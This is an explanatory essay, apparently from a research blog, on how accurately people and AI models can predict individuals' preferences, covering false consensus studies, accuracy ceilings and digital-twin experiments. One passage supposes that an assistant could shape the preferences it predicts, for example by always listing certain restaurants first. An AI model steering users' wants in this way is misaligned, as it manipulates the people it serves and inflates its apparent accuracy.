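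Warnings didn't help much either. In the remaining experiment, 122 students estimated what percentage of American adults would agree with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry". Krueger and Clement explained the bias to some students and asked them to avoid it, showed others the true figure after every estimate, and did both for a third group. Without any help, students who agreed with a statement gave estimates 12.7 points higher than those who disagreed. With both kinds of help, the gap was 9.1 points, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant. Seeing the true figures did reduce the average error from about 22 points to about 19, but mainly because students learned to make less extreme guesses.

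The true shares were known in this experiment, so it also allowed a direct test of whether people projected too much. If 70 percent of filmgoers like actors A and B, and 30 percent like C and D, someone who likes A, B and C might guess 80 percent for each of them and 20 percent for D. She is right to use her own taste as a clue, but her errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10, so she overestimates the popularity of the actors she likes and underestimates that of the one she doesn't. Guesses of 60, 60, 60 and 40 would not show this pattern. Krueger and Clement call a positive correlation between people's own answers and their errors the "truly false" consensus effect. Among their students, the correlation averaged 0.16, which is small but reliably above zero.

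The little accuracy the students had nevertheless came from projection. Their estimates correlated only 0.07 with the true shares, and the correlation fell to 0.01 when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers.

Other experiments found no such excess. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given* (2000), Engelmann and Strobel had groups of 16 people choose between two options and paid them for accurate estimates of what others had chosen. In half of the rounds, participants first saw some of the others' choices. According to *Opinions on the Tax Deductibility of Mortgages*, they saw four and predicted the remaining 11. They took their own choice into account but gave it no more weight than anyone else's, and on average too little.

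The effect returned when participants had to do a little work to find the same information. *The False Consensus Effect* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) attributes it to trouble processing information rather than to people's inflated sense of how typical they are. That can't be the whole explanation, because Krueger and Clement's students showed the effect even with the other answers in plain view. The difference might be due to pay, or to Engelmann and Strobel's participants predicting real choices by people in the same session. In either case, few people check four colleagues' orders before guessing what a fifth will want, but an assistant with access to past orders can easily do so.

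### How much weight one's own view deserves

The formula 1/(*n* + 3) assumes that a person is a random member of the group she is judging. A graduate student guessing what other graduate students think comes close to that, but one guessing about the whole country does not. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, had people predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average member of their graduate school, or their own spouse. For each participant he worked out how much weight on their own attitudes would have given the best predictions:

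| Person or group to predict | Share of predictors who projected too much |
|---|---|
| Average American consumer | 63% |
| Graduate school peer | 16% |
| Spouse | 24% |

Overall, 65 percent of participants would have been more accurate if they had given their own attitudes more weight. This was often true even of people who overestimated how much others agreed with them. They had trouble picking out other useful information and applying it consistently, so their own attitudes were the best guide they had.

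Dawes's calculation can be extended to include similarity. Let *s* be the probability that the target group is like one's own, and suppose that if it isn't, one's own group is no guide to it. With no other evidence, the justified gap is *s*/3. That is 33 points for people certain that the group is like their own, 17 for people who think it as likely as not, and zero for people who know that it isn't. A user's love of sushi should therefore affect an assistant's guess about her close friends more than its guess about clients from another country. If the assistant can see what 12 of her colleagues ordered, her own taste should move its estimate for the office by less than 7 points.

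People don't seem to make this adjustment well on their own. Krueger and Clement's students whose answers closely matched the population's should have projected more than those with unusual answers, but the correlation between how typical students were and how much they projected was 0.003. Without outside evidence, people may have no way to find out how typical they are. Experience with a particular person can help. *Why it is so hard to predict our partner's product preferences* found that people adjusted how much they projected once they had feedback on that person's attitudes. But familiarity could still make predictions worse, apparently because people failed to retrieve what they had just learned.

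A language model has never eaten sushi or ramen, so its stated preference between them is not a random draw from any human population, and Dawes's argument gives it no reason to treat that preference as evidence of what others prefer. At best, its answer summarizes what many people wrote, as altered by the developer's later training, which could make it a useful clue about people who resemble those writers. But a model that has learned from so many people should be like someone with a very large sample, so changing its own stated preference should barely change its estimate of what others want. Researchers have begun to test this prediction.

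### Recognizing a goal or a mistake

Inferring what a user wants from her actions is harder than guessing which of two stated options she favours, because the assistant has to decide which actions reflect her preferences and which are mistakes. Suppose she books a gym class every Monday and cancels it every Thursday. This pattern could mean that she wants to exercise and keeps failing, or that she enjoys making plans and dislikes exercise.

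The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that this ambiguity is general and that no amount of behaviour is enough to determine a person's preferences, because any action could come from someone pursuing one goal well or another goal badly. Yet people mostly agree on how to interpret each other's behaviour, and they do so without brain scans. *Humans interpreting humans* gives three examples: somebody who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, somebody drunk is worse at carrying out long-term plans, and a close friend who tells you an intimate secret probably trusts you.

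His explanation is that people assess one another with the same mental machinery, and often use it to assess themselves too. Their models of themselves, of other people and of what others think of them therefore tend to match. To infer preferences from behaviour, he also assumes that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what those really are. He calls this assumption normative because it helps settle what counts as a preference, which observation alone can't do.

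This projection is more basic than Dawes's. Two friends can disagree completely about sushi and still agree that ordering it by accident is a mistake. But they can agree and both be wrong, because people share biases as well as insights. Armstrong also accepts that people's models of each other differ between cultures and individuals. A reader's comment below his essay adds that an outsider could take an angry outburst for a friend's brief tantrum or a commitment to kill, even when both people involved understand it perfectly.

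An alien who only watched people's movements would have to guess these shared assumptions. A language model has an advantage because human writing interprets people's actions as well as describing them. Novels, diaries and advice columns describe people as furious, tempted or sorry, and mention purchases they regretted. In the online discussion *anthropomorphisation vs value learning type 1 vs type 2*, one contributor argues that even an alien could form something close to the ordinary human concept of motivation from ten labelled examples and plenty of unlabelled information about people. A language model has far more than ten labelled examples, so it could learn how people usually tell goals from mistakes without sharing the machinery that Armstrong describes.

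This way, the model learns only the usual interpretation. Most friends of the woman who cancels her gym classes would probably say that she wants to exercise but lacks willpower. A model trained on what such friends write would probably interpret her behavior the same way and start sending her encouraging reminders, even if what she really enjoys is the planning.

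## What is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach?

Even an assistant that could always tell whether a user had pursued a goal or made a mistake would mispredict some of her choices because of noise, the inconsistency in people's answers to the same question. Someone whose tastes haven't changed may pick ramen over curry today and curry over ramen next month. A predictor with no information about the individual is also limited by heterogeneity, the real differences between people. The best it can do is predict the majority answer for everyone, which is wrong for the minority.

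These two limits determine the accuracy ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach with the information it has. Calculating it requires knowing how often people agree with each other and with their own earlier choices. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, measured both on the same set of choices and gave a language model the same task.

### Choosing between two lives

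The researchers showed Americans pairs of life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Each story ran to several paragraphs and covered a whole life, including work, family, hobbies, income and death. In one pair from the paper, the first person is a pastor who goes mountain biking with his wife. He finds his work stressful, he and his wife try unsuccessfully to adopt a child, and he dies of cancer at 79. The other is a folk musician who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis at 73. The pastor's household earns $124,000 a year and the musician earns $83,000.

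The study used 28 basic stories and always paired people of the same sex. A computer varied the details at random, choosing an age at death between 60 and 90 and moving the income up or down by up to a third. It also added a sentence about hardship at work or good health to some stories.

Participants each judged six pairs in an online survey in spring 2025. Abdel Haq and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair or failed checks meant to catch AI-written answers. They weighted the remaining 2,907 people, who made 29,748 choices, to resemble the adult population. Many of them took a second survey four weeks later, in which one of the six pairs was repeated from the first. These 2,051 repeats show how often people make the same choice again.

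The researchers gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, and told it to answer as an adult American. In one version it had to answer immediately with a single letter, and in the other it could reason first. They ran it before publishing the human results, so it couldn't have learned the answers from them.

Because participants chose each story about half of the time overall, a correlation *r* is the share of cases in which two answers agree minus the share in which they differ. The rate of agreement is therefore (1 + *r*)/2.

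| Choices compared | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 answering immediately, and a person | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 reasoning first, and a person | 0.36 | 68% |

The correlations are the paper's, as are the first two rates of agreement. The other two rates follow from the formula.

GPT-5.4 therefore predicted what a randomly chosen American would pick better than another American's answer did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the other American's answer is noisy and reflects her own tastes, while GPT-5.4's answers are more consistent and may reflect what most people want. GPT-5.4 still agreed with people less often than they agreed with themselves.

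### From agreement to a ceiling

Abdel Haq and colleagues separate noise from heterogeneity with a simple model. Suppose that each person has a fixed preference in every pair and answers accordingly, except that on some share *ν* of occasions she picks at random. Her two answers to a repeated question are linked only if neither was a random pick, which has probability (1 − *ν*)². This must equal the correlation between the two answers:

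(1 − *ν*)² = 0.489, so *ν* = 1 − √0.489 ≈ 0.30.

Participants behaved as if they were picking at random 30 percent of the time. Half of those picks would match their real preference by luck, so they chose the life they preferred 85 percent of the time and the other one 15 percent. These rates fit the observed 74 percent agreement. Two answers agree when both match the real preference or both miss it, and 0.85² + 0.15² is about 0.74.

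Noise also reduces agreement between two different people by the same factor. Without noise, the correlation between their preferences would be 0.217/0.489, or 0.44, and they would prefer the same life in 72 percent of pairs. They would still disagree on the other 28 percent, so much of the disagreement between people is real.

The size of the typical minority depends on how opinion varies from pair to pair. The researchers assume that the share of people who prefer a given story follows a symmetric beta distribution, whose single parameter, *θ*, determines whether lopsided or even splits are more common. The correlation of 0.44 equals 1/(2*θ* + 1), so *θ* is about 0.62. At that value lopsided splits are more common, and the minority averages 20 percent.

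Now consider a predictor that always knows which life the majority prefers but nothing about the individual. It matches the 80 percent of people in the majority whenever they answer in line with their preference, and the 20 percent in the minority whenever they slip:

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 ≈ 0.71.

A predictor that knew each individual's preference would miss only the slips and reach 85 percent accuracy. The paper gives the noise rate, the minority share and the 71 percent, which it describes as the majority's average share of the answers. It doesn't give the 85 percent, but that figure follows from the same model.

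A predictor could match a person's next answer better than her own earlier answer does, because that earlier answer is noisy too. Her actual preference would be a more reliable guide. Researchers who divide a predictor's score by the person's own repeat score may therefore be underestimating the highest accuracy a predictor could reach. In the remaining 15 percent of cases, the perfect predictor would be right about what the person prefers but she would have picked the other life, and nobody could tell that from a single answer.

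At 66 to 68 percent, GPT-5.4 was close to the ceiling for a predictor that knows only the majority's preference. Some of the remaining gap comes from randomness in its own choices, which it didn't always repeat. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that it correctly inferred the majority's preference in 86 percent of pairs when it answered immediately and 92 percent when it reasoned first. They treat the remaining pairs as coin flips, half of which would match the majority by chance, so GPT-5.4 favoured the majority's choice in about 93 and 96 percent of pairs overall. These estimates are too rough to rule out a perfect score.

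Older models did about as well as GPT-5.4. GPT-4.1 had a correlation of 0.33 with people's choices, the same as GPT-5.4 without reasoning, and o3 had 0.36, the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The small GPT-4o mini reached only 0.26. One would expect such a plateau near a ceiling, where a model can improve with little change in its hit rate. If GPT-5.4 had inferred the majority's preference every time instead of 86 percent of the time, its agreement with people would have risen by less than three points.

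Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, encountered this problem with hotel reviews. They developed a method for learning how guests combine their ratings of aspects like rooms and location into an overall score. Compared with a standard linear model, it removed up to 69 percent of the avoidable error in modelling those preferences. It predicted the scores themselves only modestly better, because most of the remaining error was noise.

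The 71 percent ceiling is uncertain. The correlation between two people has a standard error of 0.043, and changing the correlation by that much in either direction puts the ceiling at about 68 or 73 percent.

### What more information could add

Information about individuals could add at most 14 percentage points of accuracy in this task, the gap between 71 and 85 percent. To capture some of that gap, the researchers told GPT-5.4 each participant's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another version, they also gave it the participant's answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as how much they valued a long life, financial comfort and giving to good causes. These questions seem highly relevant to choosing between a richer life and a longer one.

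Agreement stayed between 66 and 68 percent in every version. The added information changed GPT-5.4's choices more than simply answering again did, but it didn't bring them reliably closer to the participant's. It also made the model less consistent. With reasoning, the rate of random answers rose from 6 to 16 percent when the model had both kinds of information. Averaging over repeated answers might have revealed a small benefit, but correcting for the extra noise with the paper's formula gives a gain of at most about two percentage points.

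Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that models may not have learned how a person's characteristics relate to her preferences, since much of the text they train on reveals little about who wrote it. The attitude questions may also have been too general. Someone who says a long life is very important to her could still prefer the musician's life to the pastor's because she loves music. A record of her earlier choices might be more useful than either kind of information, but the study didn't test that.

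According to the paper, the study cannot establish whether a model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals. GPT-5.4 stood in for an average American, and its correct predictions mostly reflected preferences that most people share. The choices were also hypothetical. As the paper points out, people may say that relationships matter more to them than income and then take the better-paid job. A predictor could therefore match their answers well and still be wrong about what they do.

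The study also covers only one kind of choice, and the ceilings would differ for others. Comparing two whole lives is difficult and unfamiliar, so it probably produces more noise than choosing between two restaurants the user knows well. Where nearly everyone consistently wants the same thing, both ceilings would be close to 100 percent.

### When inconsistency isn't error

The ceiling of 85 percent depends on treating all of the inconsistency as noise, spread evenly over people and questions. The same 74 percent repeat rate could have other explanations, and they lead to very different ceilings:

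| Why people changed their answers | Best possible score for a predictor that knows the person's current preference |
|---|---|
| Every choice is equally noisy (the paper's assumption) | 85% |
| People have a firm preference in about half of the pairs and pick at random in the rest | 74% |
| One preference in ten reverses within four weeks, and the rest is evenly spread noise | 89% |
| Every changed answer reflects a changed preference | 100% |

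All of these cases except the first are hypothetical, but each is consistent with the repeat rate. In the second case, no predictor could be more accurate than the person's own earlier answer. In the third and fourth cases, the predictor has to account for changes in the person's preferences. If one preference in ten had reversed, a predictor based only on her preferences from four weeks ago would reach 81 percent accuracy instead of 89.

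Some errors could also make people look more consistent than they are. A participant might remember her first answer and repeat it, or both times favour whichever story comes first. Story order did affect participants' choices. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, story order affected its choices about five times as strongly, and in the opposite direction.

These explanations have much less effect on the ceiling for a predictor that knows only the majority's answer, because that ceiling depends on how much different people agree. The majority's lead is its share of the answers minus the minority's share. The correlation between two people's answers equals the average of the squared lead, so a correlation of 0.217 means the average lead can't be greater than √0.217, or 0.47. If that correlation is right, no predictor that gives everyone the same answer could score above 73 percent, whatever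 the reason people change their answers.

Preferences can change. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater rescored some AI-generated images after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the differences were small, and the paper attributes them to the rater becoming more sensitive to mistakes in how the images represented people, rather than to ambiguity in the images. This was only one person, but a model that had learned her old standard would have mispredicted what she now wanted.

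Some participants may also have had no preference until they read the stories, since few had probably ever considered whether they would rather be a mountain-biking pastor or a folk singer with a boot collection. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the ratings that developers use to train language models. They distinguish people who have no view but answer anyway from people who construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. If the first group's answers are random, no predictor can do better than chance on them. Someone who knows what a question will bring to mind may be able to predict the second group's answers, but the prediction may fail when the wording changes.

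Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both kinds in PRISM, a set of ratings of AI answers on a 100-point scale. When the same person rated nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by 15 points or more in 20 percent of cases. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. There is almost nothing in the greeting exchange to have a preference about, while the answer about West could seem fair or evasive depending on what the rater has in mind.

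They classified 44 cases in which the exchanges were identical but the scores were far apart. They judged that 25 involved no real view and 14 involved a preference constructed on the spot. Because they looked only at conflicting scores, these numbers don't show how common each kind of inconsistency is among ratings in general. Some of the conflicts could also be due to inattention, though Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks.

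People can also be wrong about which option they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people pick the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, she defended an answer that called Lucifer a planet, praising it as specific and accurate.

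Wu concludes that people construct these preferences as they respond. Poor memory could also explain much of the result, since participants saw only one answer on the second page and had no personal stake in either answer. Some of their explanations fitted the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that the first choice had some lasting effect. The experiment still shows that approval after the fact is weak evidence of what someone preferred. A user who explains why a finished restaurant booking is perfect might have explained a different booking just as readily.

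If people form preferences while interacting with an assistant, the assistant can also influence what it is trying to predict. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a measure based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that shapes what they want. If an assistant always lists Thai restaurants first, its user may pick Thai more often. The assistant's accuracy would then rise, and could even exceed a ceiling calculated from her earlier choices, even though it had learned nothing about her.

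### How often people agree about AI answers

People are not much more consistent when judging an assistant's answers than when choosing between lives, though the task is closer to everyday use. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74 percent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. Noise therefore varies with the strength of the preference, whereas the life-stories model assumes it is spread evenly.

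The same paper trained a model to predict these choices, and the model got 73 percent of the strong preferences right for people it had not trained on. People repeated their own strong preferences 74 percent of the time, but the model may still have room to improve. If noise were spread evenly across strong preferences, the square-root calculation would put the ceiling at about 85 percent. The repeat rate is also based on only 46 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 60 to 84 percent.

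How often people agree with each other depends on what they are comparing. In *TaP* (2025), annotators compared two language models' answers to 300 prompts and agreed almost 80 percent of the time. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared work by AI models with work by human experts in their own occupation. Two graders agreed 71 percent of the time, counting a tie as halfway between the two verdicts. They agreed more often when the AI work came from weaker models, because it was easier to distinguish from the expert's. As models improve and the differences between their answers shrink, people may agree less often about which is better, even if their preferences are as clear as before.

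Emotional support seems to be harder to judge. In *EMPATH* (2026), two licensed psychologists compared transcripts of chatbots giving emotional support and agreed on 47 percent of the 17 pairs that both had rated. With so few pairs, the result is compatible with anything from substantial disagreement to fairly good agreement. A language model acting as judge agreed with one psychologist 76 percent of the time and with the other 60 percent. In *TaP*, too, agreement between models and people reached 90 percent in some cases, higher than agreement between people. As with the life stories, a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other just because its judgments are less noisy and close to the majority's.

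Some disagreement between raters comes from real differences in what they prefer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the answers of 21 leading language models. The usual way of collecting ratings can miss this variety because the answers people choose between are too alike. Someone who wants blunt advice and someone who wants gentle advice may both pick almost at random between two gentle answers. Their choices would look like noise, and an accuracy ceiling calculated from those choices would be too low for an assistant that could offer each person the kind of advice they want.

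These limits apply to predicting one person's answer. For a group, random errors mostly cancel out. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about where advertisements should appear in AI answers, then repeatedly split the data into random halves. The halves' overall preferences matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. Noise therefore barely limits how well a predictor could estimate the group's overall preference.

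But averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, just as it doesn't with people's guesses about each other. In PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful requests to an AI are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. But a rater who gives almost everything the maximum score is unlikely to contradict herself, so part of this difference may come from how the researchers measured consistency.

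## How well do AI models predict one particular person?

In the life-stories study, GPT-5.4 was nearly as accurate as a predictor can be using only information about what most people prefer. An assistant usually has more information about its user, whose preferences may differ from the majority's. To test whether a model can use such information, researchers build digital twins, which are language models that receive data about one real person and have to answer new questions as that person would.

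The best-known results seem to contradict each other, in large part because two teams express their scores differently. One team reports that twins are 88 percent as accurate as people are at repeating their own answers. The other, working with the same panel of people, reports that twins barely improve on a model that knows nothing about the person.

### The largest test

In spring 2025, Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies, with plans published in advance, measuring 164 outcomes, such as how likely participants were to apply for a certain job or share a certain news article. The 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, politics, money and reasoning. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each person's full record, about 128,000 characters, and had it answer the new questions as that person. They repeated the test with only 14 demographic facts,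 such as age, income and political party, and again with no personal data.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The accuracy measure here gives credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, the full twin was off by 1.5 steps on average, and the model with no personal data was off by 1.6. Two and a half hours of survey answers brought the average guess closer by less than a tenth of a step. Nearly all of that gain came from the 14 demographic facts, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance.

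The correlation across people shows a clearer benefit. It isn't zero for the model given no information about the participants because they saw different versions of some questions. But 0.197 is weak, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence. If ratings follow a bell curve, a twin with that correlation would correctly pick which of two people gave the higher rating about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip.

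Some outcomes were much easier to predict. In a study that asked people how little control they felt they had, the correlation was 0.105 with demographics alone and 0.555 with the full record, perhaps because the record included questionnaires about anxiety and depression. Accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907, so the twins became much better at ranking people but hardly any better at predicting the number each person chose. Across the 19 studies, correlations tended to be higher on questions about reasoning or technology, and lower on questions about politics and questions where one answer sounds more respectable than the others.

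### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the twins' errors and describe five:

| Distortion | Example |
|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's |
| Stereotyping | Twins of liberal participants exaggerated their support for regulating fees and surcharges |
| Representation bias | Twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes |
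| Ideological bias | Twins were more favourable than their human counterparts to employers using algorithms to hire |
| Hyper-rationality | Adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others, changed what people chose but not what their twins chose |

The first two distortions also appear in the distances between answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers were 0.252 away from those of the people they represented, 0.175 from those of the model given no information about the person, and only 0.132 from those of the model given demographics. Some distance from the people is unavoidable because their own answers are noisy, but the twins' answers clearly depended heavily on the model's defaults and on demographics.

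A model's answers can reasonably vary less than people's real answers, because guessing close to the average minimizes error when the clues about a person are weak. If the correlation between guesses and real answers is 0.2, the guesses with the smallest average squared error vary only a fifth as much as the real answers. This works well for an assistant predicting how much its user will like a restaurant. It causes trouble when digital twins stand in for a whole group, because their answers leave out the strong tastes that some people in the group have.

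In one case, the twins seem to have reproduced a published finding instead of the answers of the people they represented. The famous finding is that more people agree to donate their organs when donation is the default. The twins showed this effect strongly, although the participants did not. In a less familiar test about green electricity, the participants showed a default effect and the twins did not. A model may therefore do well on a classic experiment because its training data included the result, which makes high scores on such experiments hard to interpret.

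### The same twin at 91, 62 and 16 percent

The 500 answers came from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves and used the last wave to repeat 88 questions from the earlier ones. These questions covered classic experiments on decision-making and whether people would buy 40 products at given prices. The researchers withheld the answers to these questions and had GPT-4.1-mini predict them from each person's other answers, which it did with 71.7 percent accuracy. People matched their own earlier answers with 81.7 percent accuracy, so the model's relative accuracy was 88 percent (71.7 divided by 81.7).

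Random answers would also look good on that measure. They were 59.2 percent accurate, which is 72 percent of the rate at which people matched themselves. To correct for chance, we can subtract the random score from both numbers before dividing:

(71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2) ≈ 56%.

By this measure, the twins covered a little over half of the distance between random answers and people's own consistency. Some of that distance needs no knowledge of the individual, though, since a model can learn from its training text that most people would buy cheap toothpaste. A stricter measure starts from the same model without any personal data. Toubia and colleagues didn't report that baseline, but the mega-study did, so all three measures can be worked out for its twins. This requires a ceiling, and the table borrows 0.82 from Toubia and colleagues' repeated questions:

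| What the model knew | Accuracy | Divided by the ceiling | Corrected for chance | Share of the distance from no personal data to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 91% | 62% | 16% |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 91% | 61% | 14% |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 90% | 55% | 0% |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 77% | 0% | below 0% |

All three percentages for the full twin are correct, but they measure different things. A company deciding whether to collect 500 answers from each customer needs the last one, because it could get an accuracy of 0.734 without asking anyone anything. The first column of percentages barely helps with that decision, because the model scores about 90 percent whatever information it has about the person.

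The ceiling is only illustrative. It comes from the same panel but from different questions, and a predictor could score higher than a person's rate of agreement with herself. If the true ceiling were 0.90, the full twin's three scores would be 83, 44 and 8 percent.

A low average error can also hide failures with unusual people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes tests in which models predicted people's answers to personality questionnaires from text those people had written. Many of the models' predictions stayed close to the typical person's answers or to the model's own default answers. Most people are near the average on most traits, so such predictions have small errors overall but fail for someone who is exceptionally anxious or outgoing. GPT-4 did best, but it succeeded only on some traits.

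### A better result from interviews

Scoring doesn't explain every positive result. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. Participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and answered them again two weeks later. With the interview transcript, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave exactly the same answer as the participant 69 percent of the time, with no credit for near misses. Participants exactly repeated their own answers 81 percent of the time, so GPT-4o's relative accuracy was 85 percent (69 divided by 81).

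In late 2026 Park and colleagues revised the paper, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions and added a much-needed baseline, which gives everybody the most common answer. In some versions the model also saw the participant's other survey answers, but never the ones it had to predict. The last two columns below follow from the paper's figures:

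| Source of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by people's own repeat rate | Share of the distance from the commonest answer to the repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35% | 44% | below 0% |
| The commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
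| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Predictions from demographics were only one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The interview and survey answers together closed two-thirds of the remaining gap, far more than the 16 percent in the mega-study. One study's baseline is a model without personal data and the other's is the actual most common answer, but that can't explain such a large difference.

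The newer model doesn't seem to be the main reason. Given only the interview, Opus 5.5 matched 69.4 percent of answers, about the same as GPT-4o two years earlier, although removing the 27 questions makes the comparison inexact. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, and none significantly outperformed GPT-4.1.

A more likely reason is how closely the questions were related to the information the model had been given. According to Park and colleagues, participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten in their interviews, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions that she is studying full-time probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The participant's other answers to the same survey also help, since a person's views on one kind of government spending are some evidence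 of her views on another. In the mega-study, the digital twins had to use personality tests and reasoning puzzles to predict answers to questions about luxury handbags or invented news headlines.

Park and colleagues' data support this explanation. Their participants played five games for real money, choosing, for instance, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Opus 5.5, given both the interview and the survey answers, had an error of 0.29, while people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The same model with the same information could predict what people said about their lives and opinions, but it predicted their choices in the games no better than the average did. It erred towards the choices that earn the most, much like the hyper-rational twins in the mega-study.

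The other four distortions were weaker in the revised study. With demographics alone, Opus 5.5's answers matched its own generic answers 75 percent of the time and the actual person's 61 percent of the time. With the interview and survey answers, those figures were 64 and 73 percent. Its answers also became closer to the person's own than to a demographic stereotype. The accuracy gap between people with different levels of education shrank from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points, and there was hardly any political lean. But the twins' answers still varied less than people's, so a simulated group would look too uniform.

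Park and two co-authors have a financial interest in these results because they founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of people. The researchers collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed, but made the revision afterward. They have published their code and overall results, and other researchers can apply for access to individual answers.

### Is the model or the information the problem?

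A prediction may be weak because the model uses its information badly or because the information has little to do with the question. To distinguish the two, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional statistical program, on the same personal records. Unlike the twins, it could learn from other participants' real answers to the question it was predicting. Even after training on 650 people, the correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29.

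The twins' correlation of about 0.2 is therefore weak mainly because hundreds of answers about personality and reasoning are little help in predicting how someone will respond to a new situation. The twins did fairly well compared with XGBoost. They were given nobody's answers to the new questions, while XGBoost had to train on about 180 people's answers to match their correlations. The twins did less well at predicting exact answers, where XGBoost needed only about 75 people's answers to match them.

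More data of the same kind brings little improvement. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 percent of each interview, the share of answers that Opus 5.5 matched fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. A bullet-point summary scored 68.7 percent, so the model depended much more on the facts in the interview than on how people expressed themselves. In the mega-study, a summary a tenth as long as the full record did about as well. Interviews and surveys were equally useful overall, but interviews helped more with questions about work, religion and well-being, while surveys helped more with attitudes. Using both scored about three points higher than using either alone.

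Organizing a person's survey answers better can make predictions somewhat more accurate. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a model rewrite each person's survey record under three headings: background, how the person makes decisions, and how the person evaluates options. For 100 respondents, accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 1.2 with GPT-5.4-mini. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* reports a larger gain.

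That 2026 paper describes a method for learning which earlier answers are relevant to which new questions. On Toubia and colleagues' data, the method raised GPT-5.4-nano's share of exact matches from 57 to 62 percent in one wave and from 56 to 63 percent in another.

### Words and choices

An assistant is more likely to work from a record of its user's clicks and purchases, and perhaps a few sentences about what she likes, than from a two-hour interview. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared these two sources. Some predictors used written profiles of people's preferences, while others used collaborative filtering, the standard method of recommending what people with similar histories have liked.

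The written profiles did substantially better when there was little history and remained competitive as the history grew. Simple combinations of both sources did best. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, an earlier Google paper, also reports that for nearly new users, language models given only preferences stated in words could compete with methods based on rated items.

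Words have an advantage over choices because a choice rarely shows the reason behind it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that options usually differ in many ways at once. Suppose a user has picked the same Thai restaurant five times. It is quiet, cheap and close to her office, and any of these could be the reason. If she is planning a birthday dinner across town, the assistant needs to know which one it was. If she says "I can't stand shouting over music", the assistant learns that she wants somewhere quiet, which it might not learn from five more visits.

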